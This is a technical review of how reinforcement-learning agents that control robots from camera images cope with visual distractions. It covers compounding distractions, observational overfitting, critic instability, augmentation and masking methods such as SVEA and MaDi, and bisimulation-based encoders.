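Cropped SAC's score falls from 962 to 173 under dynamic distractions at the easy level, where each camera angle shifts by at most 9° and colours change by at most a tenth of their range. Cropped QT-Opt, which does equally well on clean images, still scores 428. The gap is more than three times the standard error, so algorithms that perform equally on clean images can differ greatly in robustness. Stone and colleagues don't explain QT-Opt's lead. Special tuning for images can't be the reason, because they ran both algorithms with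 published settings, and QT-Opt's came from learning with the true state.

At the medium level with dynamic distractions, all six learners score between 93 and 117. To interpret these low scores, Stone and colleagues add a blind baseline, which keeps the medium settings but turns the camera around so that the images never show the robot or its target. A blind learner can still collect some reward, because a moving arm will sometimes pass over the target by chance.

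In the medium dynamic setting, the learners that see images barely beat the blind one on average across the six tasks. The blind scores appear only as averages in bar charts, so the Reacher scores of 93 and 117 can't be compared with a blind score on that task. But cropping, which raises SAC's score on clean Reacher by almost 800 points, doesn't help here (103 without it, 93 with it). Most likely none of these policies makes much use of the images.

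### Do distractions make each other worse?

Suppose each distraction takes away a fixed share of the score, whatever else is in the picture. The shares that remain should then multiply. For cropped SAC at the easy dynamic level, the camera alone leaves 0.72 of the clean score, colours leave 0.80 and the background leaves 0.75. Together they should leave

0.72 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.43.

The mean score over the six tasks falls from 836 to 270, a measured share of 0.32, whereas the product predicts a score of about 361. At the medium dynamic level, the product is 0.26 and the measured share is 0.11. Stone and colleagues make 16 such comparisons with cropped learners, and the measured share is below the product in all of them, although sometimes only just (0.22 against 0.24 for cropped SAC at the easy static level). They conclude that the distractions compound.

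Part of such a gap can come from averaging over tasks. For example, one distraction might halve the score on one task and leave a second task unaffected, while another distraction does the reverse. Each distraction alone leaves an average of 0.75 of the original score, and multiplying these averages gives 0.56. With both present, each task keeps 0.5 of its score, even though neither distraction has made the other worse. Averaging could easily produce a gap of 0.02, but it is a less convincing explanation for a fall from 0.26 to 0.11.

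The choice of videos may also contribute. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the combined scores as results on held-out videos, a detail Stone and colleagues don't specify. If the background factor of 0.75 came from videos used in training, the combined test was harder for that reason as well.

Xie and colleagues later studied robot arms that learn from demonstrations and found that two changes together usually did little more harm than the harder one alone. They tested 21 pairs of changes in simulation, such as new lighting with a new table texture. For 16 of the pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate for the harder change alone. On a real robot, a new table texture reduced success to 52.8%, and adding new distractor objects reduced it only to 50.0%.

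Results from two benchmarks for models that act on camera images and a written instruction suggest the opposite. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that pairs of disturbances consistently harmed one such model more than would be expected if their effects were independent, based on 2,000 trials per pair. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the model Cosmos Policy succeeded in 82% to 99% of trials when each of four disturbances was applied separately, but in about 12% when two or three of them were combined.

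*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) avoids the averaging problem by starting the robot from the same 400 configurations under each of six disturbances and under all six together. For one model at medium severity, 13.5% of the configurations succeeded under each disturbance alone but failed under the combination. Another 13.75% failed under at least one disturbance alone but succeeded under the combination. More than a quarter of the outcomes changed, but the average barely moved because the two groups nearly cancelled out. Another model had a net loss of 11 percentage points. Disturbances therefore do compound in some systems, but an average can hide or exaggerate the effect.

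Stone and colleagues' learners also differ from all these robots because they must learn from reward while the distractions are present. A learner that has just reached the target by luck must recognise the arm's position well enough to do it again. Each distraction alone may only slow this learning, while three together may prevent it from starting. Performance would then fall much further than the product of the separate losses, but nobody has tested this explanation on this benchmark.

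### What the suite leaves out

Unlike *LIBERO-Plus*, the suite has no pixel noise. Its distractors also look nothing like the target, so a learner can pick out Reacher's target in front of a street scene by its shape, which won't work if several similar discs are drifting around. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds moving distractors of this kind, at nine levels of difficulty, to tasks where an agent navigates between rooms, pushes an object or handles a cube.

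The distractors also never touch or cover the robot, because the videos play in the background. The Reacher arm doesn't touch anything. The finger, cup and walking tasks involve contact, but none of the six tasks requires a robot to grasp an object and put it somewhere, which is what many people want a camera-guided arm to do.

The 2021 scores are also long out of date. On Reacher at the medium dynamic level, cropped SAC had scored 93 and cropped QT-Opt 105. By the end of 2021, CoRe had reached 445 after 500,000 steps and 801 after a million. At the easy dynamic level, Freed and colleagues now report 930, compared with 428 for cropped QT-Opt.

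## Why reward alone trains a fragile image encoder

CoRe and the method of Freed and colleagues both train the encoder to predict more than the value of an action, and both perform far better than cropped SAC on the Distracting Control Suite. Reward alone evidently doesn't teach the encoder everything it needs. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some for why policies that learn well then fail on unfamiliar images, and others for why some policies never learn.

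### Pixels that track progress

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner, along with background objects such as clouds. The timer advances as the character does, so it predicts progress on the training levels. A policy that saw only the scoreboard could reach the training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the score on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are modest but larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

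Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, and they reproduce it in a linear control problem. The observation has two parts, both computed from the true state s:

o₁ = W₁s and o₂ = W₂s.

The matrix W₁ is the same in every level, while W₂ changes from level to level. Both preserve lengths and angles, so W₁ᵀW₁ and W₂ᵀW₂ are identity matrices. If Ps is the best action, the policy

a = α · P W₁ᵀ o₁ + (1 − α) · P W₂ᵀ o₂

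outputs Ps in its training level for any α. The reward is the same whether the policy ignores the second part (α = 1) or relies on it entirely (α = 0), but only α = 1 works in a new level. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly as the square root of the number of irrelevant features. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the reliance on o₂.

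In all these tests the irrelevant features depend on the state, so their correlation with progress is built in. A street video behind Reacher has no such link to the arm, but it can still correlate with the return by accident. Over N independent episodes, the measured correlation between an irrelevant feature and the return scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The largest of d such correlations is about

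√(2 ln d / N).

For the 12,288 numbers in a 64 by 64 colour image, this gives 0.43 after 100 episodes and 0.04 after 10,000. The calculation is only an illustration, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and a real image has far fewer independent features. But because of the logarithm, the result changes slowly with the number of features, and 100 independent features would still give 0.30 after 100 episodes.

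Accidental correlations might therefore mislead a learner early on. They less convincingly explain cropped SAC's near-blind performance at the suite's medium level, because the largest correlation should have fallen to about 0.2 by the end of a standard 500-episode run.

The network's design also affects how much it overfits, and extra capacity doesn't necessarily make a policy rely more on irrelevant detail. Song and colleagues showed the policy only the irrelevant part of the observation, so it could succeed only by memorising levels. A small standard network memorised 30 levels but not 50. A network with shortcut connections between layers memorised 2 but not 5, and a larger version of it could not memorise even 2.

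### A critic that fits its own errors

Until the Reacher arm learns to find its target, the reward is 0 at almost every stored step. The critic therefore learns almost entirely from the output of its own slowly updated copy, which started with random weights. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues argue that a convolutional encoder is flexible enough to fit these arbitrary numbers, and that fitting them ruins its features.

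To isolate the problem, one experiment used 15,000 steps from a cheetah robot that moved at random. It trained a critic and its encoder on this fixed data until the error settled, and only then trained an actor to maximise the critic's estimates. The images had no distractors.

| Input to the critic | Critic's final error | Return of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Images with random shifts | 0.021 | 86.5 ± 11.3 |
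| Images without shifts | 0.0021 | 9.2 ± 12.1 |
| True state | 0.012 | 79.1 ± 7.7 |
| Images, random fixed encoder | 0.023 | 43.6 ± 20.2 |
| Images, fixed encoder from a run with shifts | 0.012 | 77.6 ± 18.5 |

The critic without shifts had by far the lowest error but produced the worst policy. Throughout training, its estimates agreed almost perfectly with its own targets but poorly with the returns in the data. Even a random fixed encoder did better, which may explain why a random encoder also beat the trained one on Merckling and colleagues' clean images. Strengthening the reward signal also helped. Rescaling the rewards raised the return to 38.6, and summing ten steps of real reward before using the critic's estimate raised it to 36.5.

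The damage arises in the grid of features that a convolutional layer produces. Fitting arbitrary targets pushes neighbouring positions in conflicting directions. These pushes persist across training batches instead of averaging out, so the encoder comes to respond to fine pixel detail. Without shifts, its features were 2.85 times as sensitive to small changes in the image as with them. The critic's estimates also varied less with the action (a variance of 0.0044, compared with 0.0129 with shifts), which is a serious defect because the actor learns from how the estimates differ between actions.

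Randomly shifting the images spreads each gradient over nearby positions. Cetin and colleagues built a layer, A-LIX, that does this without altering the images. It randomly mixes each feature with its neighbours, over a range that adapts during training. On the easy Reacher task with clean images, A-LIX scores 966 after 3 million frames, compared with 940 for DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ that uses random shifts. Plain SAC scores 115, but it differs from A-LIX in more than this layer.

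Convolutional encoders avoid this problem when the training target is reliable. Cetin and colleagues trained one without shifts to copy an expert's actions over 500,000 steps, and its policy matched the expert. Merckling and colleagues' encoder, trained on demonstrations, also had a reliable target.

All of this evidence comes from clean images. A moving background could well make the problem worse, because it gives the encoder more unique detail that it can use to fit arbitrary targets, but these experiments don't test that.

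### Encoder or critic?

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, attribute most of the problem instead to a loss of plasticity in the critic's later layers. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data, and a network can lose it after training on targets that keep changing. Ma and colleagues froze an encoder that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, then trained the rest of DrQ-v2 with and without random shifts. The shifts still helped a great deal, even though they couldn't have improved the frozen encoder.

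In another experiment, Ma and colleagues trained without shifts for a million steps and then restored the critic's plasticity. They froze its head h, the layers after the encoder, and replaced its output with

h(z) + h₁(z) − h₂(z),

where z is the representation. The new heads h₁ and h₂ start with identical weights and cancel out, so nothing changes at first, but h₁ can then learn afresh while h₂ stays fixed. Performance improved significantly. Timing mattered as well: introducing random shifts only after the critic had lost its plasticity did not rescue the run.

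Ma and colleagues' frozen-encoder result seems to contradict that of Cetin and colleagues, who got 77.6 from a frozen encoder without any shifts. A good encoder may be enough to protect a critic in a short experiment but not in a long one. Cetin and colleagues' critic learned once from a small fixed dataset, while Ma and colleagues' critic had to keep learning as the policy and the data changed. The encoders also differed, as Cetin and colleagues took theirs from a successful run on the same task and Ma and colleagues used one trained on photographs.

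Ma and colleagues also found that random shifts raised the share of active units in the critic but made little difference in the encoder. They acknowledge that this measure has known limitations for convolutional networks, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the encoder is sound. Both groups attribute the problem to unreliable targets early in training. They disagree about which layers are most affected, and quite possibly both the encoder and the head are.

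More recent experiments also suggest that the encoder is not the only source of fragility. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve pretrained robot models that act on images and instructions. Training collapsed when the actor's images were altered. When only the critic's images were altered, training remained stable and success rates held or improved in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) examines robot policies that learn from demonstrations, without reward. Late in training, these policies became less likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Freezing the encoder did not stop this decline, which also occurred in policies that received the true state and had no image encoder.

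*Impoola* (2025) changes the connection between encoder and head by averaging each feature map into a single number, which makes the network less sensitive to shifts in the image. Like random-shift augmentation, this limits how much the later layers can rely on the exact position of a detail, but it does so through the network's design.

### What never varied in training

Reward can distinguish between two encoders only if they lead to different behaviour on the training images. Suppose the background is black throughout training. An encoder that responds to absolute brightness can earn as much reward as one that responds to contrast, even though only the second would still work against a grey background.

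*Visual Bias in Simulated Users* (Selder, Beylier and colleagues, 2026) tested this sensitivity with 247 simulated computer users. Each controls a muscle-driven model of a human arm and learns by reinforcement learning to point at a target or follow it with a fingertip. The images are greyscale, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The study varied the brightness of the background, of any distractor, and of the target and arm together.

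Without a distractor, pointing succeeded in 70% to 100% of trials, depending on the brightness of the objects and background. Training with black objects on a black background gave the best result but the least robust policy, whose success collapsed after even minor changes in brightness. Other policies were more robust, especially when the objects stayed darker or lighter than the background, as they had been in training. For instance, a policy trained on objects darker than the background did best when they stayed darker, even if both shades changed.

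Selder and colleagues suggest that the black-on-black policies learned a shortcut, treating any pixel above zero as part of an object. That would explain the collapse in front of a grey background, but it is a conjecture. It is also unclear how the arm finds the target, because a perfectly black target on a perfectly black background would be invisible. Either the rendering leaves some trace of the target or the arm finds it without visual input. A blind control, like the one in the Distracting Control Suite, would have helped show which.

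The smaller differences in success rate are also uncertain. Each policy had only 20 test trials, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points at 90% success, and most configurations had only one training run.

When the distractor was stationary and had the same shape as the target, only brightness distinguished the two, and performance fell as they became closer in brightness. With a moving distractor, brightness hardly mattered. Selder and colleagues attribute this to the motion, which seems right, although the policies in the moving condition also received a tenth of a second of images instead of a single frame.

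Lack of variety in training explains why a policy fails when something new appears, as in Stone and colleagues' first experiment, but not why their agents also struggled with distractions that were present from the start.

### Averaging out noise

An encoder should be able to handle mild pixel noise easily by averaging across pixels. If one pixel carries a signal of 50 with noise of standard deviation 10, the noise level Merckling and colleagues used, a linear reading from that pixel is typically off by 10/50, or 20%. If 100 pixels carry the same signal with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise to 10/√100 = 1 and the error to 2%.

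An encoder can in principle learn this averaging from reward. Consider a linear estimate w·x of a fixed target y, with independent noise of variance σ² added to every pixel in x. The expected squared error is

(w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

If several pixels carry the same signal, spreading the weight evenly over them makes the second term as small as possible, so minimising the critic's error favours averaging. But early in training, this benefit is small compared with the critic's other errors. For a true value v, going from 1 pixel to 100 cuts the squared error due to noise from 0.04v² to 0.0004v². If other errors still put the critic off by half of v, they contribute a squared error of 0.25v², and the critic's target is also wrong.

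*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) gives some evidence that reward is a poor signal for learning to ignore noise. Its experiments add independent random numbers to the true state of simulated robots, without using images. A learner trained on reward alone did worse than one that also predicted the next observation, even though that meant trying to predict the random numbers too. Learners trained to predict their own next representation coped better as the number of distractors grew, but with 128 distractors every method did badly on a four-legged robot. The reward-only learner struggled here even though ignoring a separate noisy input is simpler than averaging noise out of pixels.

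### Predicting the reward directly

If the critic's moving target is to blame, the same reward should work better as a fixed target. Tomar and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on six Control Suite tasks with driving videos in the background. They kept SAC and added two terms to the encoder's loss:

‖φ(o′) − P(φ(o), a)‖² + (r − R(P(φ(o), a)))².

Here P is a small network that predicts the next representation, and R is another that predicts the reward from P's output. The reward r is already in the replay buffer, so R has a correct target from the first step, however inaccurate the critic is. With these additions, scores with the videos were only slightly below those on clean images. Plain SAC did worse in both conditions. The training and test videos came from the same class, so the result is weak evidence about performance with unfamiliar kinds of background.

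Most of the benefit came from predicting the reward. Removing P, which predicts the next vector, lowered scores slightly on most tasks. Removing R, which predicts the reward, made the representation collapse, since an encoder that gives every image the same vector makes the next vector trivial to predict. The critic's error should have counteracted this collapse, but Tomar and colleagues believe the error is too noisy early in training when distractors are present. Training P to match the critic's value estimates instead of the reward worked less well. This supports the moving-target explanation, because the critic already receives the reward and R adds no new information about the task.

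Replacing R with a linear function of the representation lowered the scores considerably, perhaps because the representation then kept little beyond what the immediate reward required.

Neither added term penalises an encoder for keeping a distractor that is easy to predict. A representation that contains both the arm and a steadily rolling ball can satisfy both terms perfectly. Freed and colleagues, who also train for reward and dynamics, add a bottleneck of fixed capacity so that keeping irrelevant detail leaves less room for relevant detail.

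Reward prediction also depends on informative rewards. Tomar and colleagues describe their six tasks as having dense rewards, meaning that such rewards come often. If an arm receives only zero rewards for a long time, R can succeed by always predicting zero, and a constant representation again satisfies both terms. In the ball-in-cup task, which has sparse rewards, they obtained robust performance by also training the encoder to redraw the robot on a black background. This extra training requires someone to supply a picture of the robot without the distractor, and it did not prevent a failure on easy Reacher.

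## Training on altered images and masking irrelevant pixels

If the background never changes during training, an encoder trained on reward can't learn to ignore it. Augmentation adds the missing variety by altering stored images while leaving their actions and rewards unchanged. Random cropping only shifts the image, so preparing a policy for new colours or for a video behind the robot requires changing the scene's appearance. Such strong alterations tend to destabilise training.

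### Recoloured and overlaid images

Two strong alterations are common. Random convolution passes the image through a convolutional layer with fresh random weights, which changes colours and textures but mostly preserves shapes. Random overlay blends the image o with an unrelated photograph x:

õ = 0.5 · o + 0.5 · x.

Both alterations preserve the arm's position, so the correct value of an action stays the same. A critic trained to output that value for many versions of a scene can't rely on the background's shade, so training pushes the encoder to discard it.

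Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, describe two problems with altering all of a learner's images. First, the critic's target depends on its estimate for the next observation, so if an alteration shifts that estimate, the same stored step has a different target each time it is used in training. Second, altered images are harder to fit, and while the critic's error on them stays large, they dominate the gradient and worsen the estimates for clean images. Averaging over more altered copies, as DrQ does, steadies training, but DrQ then needed about six times as much computing time to match the sample efficiency of their method.

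### Clean targets and mixed images

That method, SVEA, computes the target y from the clean next observation. It then trains the critic on both a clean and an altered version of the current one, by reducing

½ · (Q(φ(o), a) − y)² + ½ · (Q(φ(õ), a) − y)².

The actor trains only on clean images, which still have DrQ's small random shifts. It becomes more robust indirectly, because it shares the encoder trained on the critic's error.

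In a test on the walking task with random convolution, including both clean and altered images in the critic's loss mattered more for stability than computing the targets from clean images. When the loss used only altered images, the training return was 596 with clean targets and 560 with altered ones. Adding clean images to the loss raised these returns to 833 and 872. Clean targets may still help with unfamiliar colours, where SVEA scored 760 with them and 605 without, but that difference is less than two standard errors over five runs.

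Hansen and colleagues also trained a simulated Kinova arm to hold its gripper above a red mark, then tested it with new camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds. When the training images were altered only by small shifts, success fell from 100% in training to 60% in the tests. When random convolution was also applied to every image, success was 59% in training and 77% in the tests. The training score was probably lower because the learner had trained only on altered images. SVEA succeeded 100% of the time in training and 89% in the tests.

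Newer work also supports mixing for world models. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) applies overlays to half of each training batch and only small shifts to the other half. On easy Reacher and the pole task, this learner averaged 823 under unseen distractions, compared with 690 when trained with small shifts alone and 399 with an overlay on every image. Across six Control Suite tasks and seven kinds of distraction, it averaged 778, compared with 726 for SVEA.

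### A mask in front of the encoder

In SVEA, the encoder must discard the background itself. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network, the masker, that dims irrelevant pixels before they reach the encoder.

The input is three stacked frames. The masker processes each frame separately through three convolutional layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The model multiplies the pixel's red, green and blue values by this number, so a 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and a 0 turns it black. The masked frames are restacked and passed through the shared encoder to the actor and critic. The masker has roughly 10,000 parameters, about 0.2% of the total.

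There are no labels for which pixels matter, and no extra loss. The critic's squared error L flows back through the critic and encoder to the masked image. If pixel i has colour values x_ic and mask value m_i, its masked values are m_i · x_ic, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂m_i = Σ_c x_ic · ∂L/∂(m_i · x_ic).

This derivative then updates the masker's weights. The actor's loss updates neither the encoder nor the masker.

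Dimming the tip of the arm would make values harder to estimate, so training the mask to reduce the critic's error keeps the tip visible. The error only provides a signal for masking an irrelevant pixel if that pixel varies across the training images. MaDi gets this variation by training on both clean and overlaid images, as SVEA does. Suppose the critic's estimate contains a term w · m · x from one irrelevant pixel, where w is the critic's weight, m is the mask value and x is the pixel's value, and overlays make x vary with variance σ². The pixel then adds w²m²σ² to the expected squared error. Training can reduce this by lowering either m or w. SVEA has no mask, so it relies on lowering w.

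Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that could take any value without affecting the optimal policy or its Q-function. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. An arm may occupy hundreds of pixels, and changing any single one would still leave the arm's position obvious, so each arm pixel would count as a distraction when considered alone. Training avoids this problem because the critic's error depends on the whole mask at once.

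### Unseen videos

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark tests policies trained on clean Control Suite images against random colours and video backgrounds. The easy video setting uses 10 videos and keeps the original floor, while the hard setting uses 100 and also replaces the floor.

The table gives average returns over six tasks, not including Reacher, with five runs per task. SGQN is a rival method that trains its encoder to predict which pixels most affect the critic's estimate, which adds about 1.6 million parameters. The last column uses the Distracting Control Suite at a low intensity. Its distractions appear only in testing, unlike those in Stone and colleagues' main benchmark.

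| Learner | Clean | Easy videos | Hard videos | Videos, colours and camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 642 | 563 | 175 | 195 |
| DrQ | 891 | 763 | 179 | 297 |
| SVEA | 875 | 845 | 481 | 363 |
| SGQN | 789 | 778 | 626 | 473 |
| MaDi | 865 | 863 | 664 | 459 |

MaDi's score barely drops with the easy videos and falls by about a quarter with the hard ones. Its lead over SGQN is small and depends on the task. With the hard videos, SGQN is clearly better at walking (718 against 504) and at spinning a hinged body (554 against 358).

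Most of the improvement over SAC comes from the overlays. On the hard videos, the masker alone raised SAC's score only from 175 to 183, while overlays alone (SVEA) raised it to 481 and the two together raised it to 664. A mask therefore seems to help only when the agent has another way to learn during training which pixels are irrelevant.

These scores are for agents trained on clean images and then tested with distractors. In preliminary experiments, every algorithm performed badly when trained directly with video backgrounds, both in simulation and on a robot. MaDi therefore improves generalisation, but there is no evidence yet that it helps when distractors are present from the start of training.

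### A physical arm in front of a screen

Grooten and colleagues also trained and tested MaDi on a real UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. A camera on the arm's tip faces a monitor showing a red circle at a random position, and the arm has to bring the camera close to the circle. The reward counts red pixels in the camera image, with more weight near the centre, so it is highest when the circle appears large and central.

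The policy commands the speeds of five joints. It receives the joint angles, the joint velocities and its previous action along with three camera images, so it needs the camera only to find the target. Each attempt lasts six seconds. The policy trained for 100,000 steps in front of a white screen, and the tests used five videos played behind the circle. The table shows the average reward per step in the last tenth of an attempt, with standard errors over five runs.

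| Learner | White screen | Unseen videos |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.38 ± 0.09 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| RAD | 1.32 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.07 |
| SVEA | 1.18 ± 0.37 | 0.47 ± 0.14 |
| MaDi | 1.95 ± 0.09 | 0.74 ± 0.07 |

With videos playing, SAC and RAD rarely completed the task. MaDi often ended near the best position, although it moved more slowly than in front of a white screen. It leads SAC by about five standard errors but SVEA by less than two.

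With the videos playing, MaDi kept 38% of its white-screen reward and SVEA kept 40%. MaDi therefore already had its advantage over SVEA with the white screen, and the videos didn't widen it in relative terms. On this robot, the masker may have helped more with learning to reach than with ignoring the videos.

### Guessing what will change

Augmentation works only if the designer guesses correctly which changes don't matter, and the right guess depends on the test. In Hansen and colleagues' experiments, SVEA did about equally well on random colours whether it was trained with random convolution or overlays. With natural videos behind the walking robot, it scored 612 with convolution and 819 with overlays. The wrong choice can cancel the benefit entirely. On the hard videos, MaDi averaged 156 with random convolution, slightly below plain SAC.

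The pretrained robot models in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* show a similar pattern and were also tested on noisy images. Training the critic with overlays raised one model's success rate under sensor noise from 40.7% to 67.8%. For a second model, random shifts worked better overall and raised success with new camera viewpoints from 39.4% to 58.8%, while overlays lowered it to 34.0%. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The vision network stayed frozen, so any benefit must have reached the actor through better value estimates rather than a better encoder.

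Geometric changes are a particular weakness. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests them separately from changes in appearance and finds that earlier methods are not robust to the geometric ones. Park and colleagues still report difficulty with unseen camera rotations.

An alteration can also remove information that the task requires. Suppose an arm must reach a red disc and ignore a green one of the same size. Random convolution recolours the whole picture with a single random layer, so the discs usually still differ in colour, but the picture may no longer show which was red. If the correct value is V₁ when the left disc is the target and V₂ when the right one is, and both are equally likely, the estimate with the lowest squared error is (V₁ + V₂)/2, which doesn't help the arm choose between the discs. Training on SVEA's clean images still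 encourages the encoder to keep colour, but training on its altered images encourages it to discard colour. None of the experiments described here tests such a task.

### Lookalikes, occlusion and noise

MaDi's masker can't distinguish a target from a drifting disc that looks exactly like it. Its three layers each use filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so the mask value for a pixel depends only on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in a single frame. The masker therefore receives no information about motion or wider surroundings. Later layers can still use that information, but the mask doesn't help them tell the disc from the target. The UR5 experiment avoided the problem by using videos without strong reds, partly because the reward depended on detecting red.

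Occlusion is a worse problem because a mask can't reveal what is hidden. If a ball covers the tip of the arm, dimming the ball only leaves a dark patch over the tip. A mask also can't remove noise from the arm's own pixels, because it multiplies each pixel's signal and noise by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged. It can therefore suppress noise only in pixels the agent doesn't need.

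### Separating content from style

A method from July 2026 tries to separate relevant from irrelevant information in the representation instead of in the image. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, split the encoder's output into 100 numbers for content, μ, and 100 for style, ε. SAC receives only the content. With μ̃ as the content of an altered image and z as the encoder's output for the clean one, their method, T2RD, trains three relations:

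- μ̃ should match μ, the content of the clean image;
- a decoder should recover z from μ̃ and the clean image's ε;
- μ̃ and the action should predict the content of the next clean image.

The first relation removes from the content whatever the alteration changed. The second preserves the remaining information, and the third is meant to narrow the content to what matters for the task. Wang and colleagues give the robot's shadow as an example of irrelevant content. But a shadow that follows the robot is as predictable as the robot, so training on prediction alone does not push the encoder to discard it.

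T2RD had the best score in 9 of 15 combinations of task and test on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. The hard videos give a more mixed picture:

| Task | SVEA | SGQN | T2RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 385 | 739 | 444 |
| Standing | 834 | 851 | 895 |
| Ball in cup | 403 | 782 | 616 |
| Spinning | 335 | 822 | 833 |
| Pole swing-up | 393 | 544 | 725 |
| Average | 470 | 748 | 703 |

T2RD scores highest on three of the five tasks, but SGQN, from 2022, has the higher average. The comparison doesn't include MaDi, and the MaDi scores from Grooten and colleagues can't safely be compared with these results, because SGQN averages only 611 on the same five tasks in their experiments.

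Much of T2RD's gain over SVEA comes from its augmentation, which applies either random convolution or an overlay to each batch, with equal probability. Giving SVEA the same augmentation raised its score from 335 to 650 on the spinning task and from 393 to 592 on the pole task, closing about three-fifths of the gap to T2RD. Alternating between alterations may work better than combining them, since in the pretrained robot models, applying both an overlay and a shift to the same image did worse than using the better of the two alone.

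Wang and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to reach a red mark and tested it against four changed backgrounds. T2RD's average return was 24.1, compared with 17.2 for SGQN and −10.1 for SVEA. Removing any one of the three relations lowered the average to between 19.8 and 22.6, a small drop given how much the runs varied. The researchers haven't yet tried T2RD on a physical robot, and they acknowledge that it could discard information the task needs when style matters, for example when a robot navigates by the texture of the ground.

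## Distances between states based on reward, tested under noise

Augmentation relies on a designer's guesses about what doesn't matter, but a learner could in principle find this out from its own rewards. If moving the ball never changes the rewards the arm can get, now or later, then the ball is irrelevant. Bisimulation formalizes this idea, and researchers have used it to train image encoders since 2020. Early results were encouraging, but a large comparison in 2025 cast doubt on them.

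### When two states count as the same

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Because this definition is recursive, it accounts for future rewards as well as immediate ones. Suppose the arm's tip is outside the target in two states, so both earn 0 now. If some sequence of torques brings the tip into the target from one state but not from the other, the two states aren't bisimilar. A representation that distinguishes such states has to retain the joint angles.

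As a yes-or-no test, bisimulation is too strict for continuous movement, because two arm positions a millimetre apart reach the target at slightly different moments. In 2004 Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the test with a distance, the bisimulation metric:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ { |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + γ · W(P(· | s₁, a), P(· | s₂, a)) }.

Here R is the reward, P is the distribution of next states, γ is the discount and d is the distance between two states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance d between the two next states.

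The best discounted returns achievable from two states differ by at most d, the distance between them, so an encoder that merges states with a small d loses little that matters for the task.

### Distances on a reaching arm

In a version of Reacher with γ = 0.99, the agent earns 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. Two images show the same arm and target and differ only in the ball. Any torque earns the same reward in both and moves the arm in the same way, so the next two images also differ only in the ball. The reward difference is 0 at every step, so the distance between the two images is 0. Luo and colleagues prove that this distance is 0 for states that differ only in distractors in every exogenous block MDP, even if the arm moves partly at random, because W can pair the outcomes in which the arm ends up in the same place.

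Now compare an arm resting with its tip inside the target and an arm resting with its tip outside. With zero torque, both stay where they are, one earning 1 forever and the other 0. The distance then satisfies

d = 1 + 0.99 · d, so d = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

No two states can be further apart, since their rewards never differ by more than 1.

The distance is 100 even if the second tip rests just outside the target and a sensible policy would move it inside in ten steps. The maximum over actions makes the metric pessimistic, because it counts torques that no good policy would choose. It is also very hard to compute when there are infinitely many possible torques. In 2020 Castro proposed a policy-dependent version, which drops the maximum and compares only what the current policy would earn from each state. If that policy needs ten steps to bring the second tip inside and then holds it there,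 the distance is

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.6.

### Training an encoder to match the distances

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, built Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC, on the policy-dependent metric. DBC trains an encoder so that the distance between two representations equals the distance between the states behind them. It pairs each stored step i with another step j from the same training batch and reduces

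( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂(P̂(zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(zⱼ, aⱼ)) )².

The vectors zᵢ and zⱼ are the representations of the two observations, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between their entries. P̂ is a small network that predicts the next representation as a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry. For two such distributions, the variant W₂ of the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula:

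W₂ = √( ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖σᵢ − σⱼ‖² ).

Suppose two representations are 3 apart, their rewards are 1 and 0, and their predicted next representations are 5 apart. The target distance is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so training pushes the two representations apart. Training alternates between this loss, the loss for P̂, and SAC, whose critic also updates the encoder.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine Control Suite tasks with ten runs each. On clean images, a method that learns by reconstruction generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, DBC's scores held steady while the other methods' scores began to fall. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than the others. A policy trained with the circles also worked with natural videos that were not used in its training.

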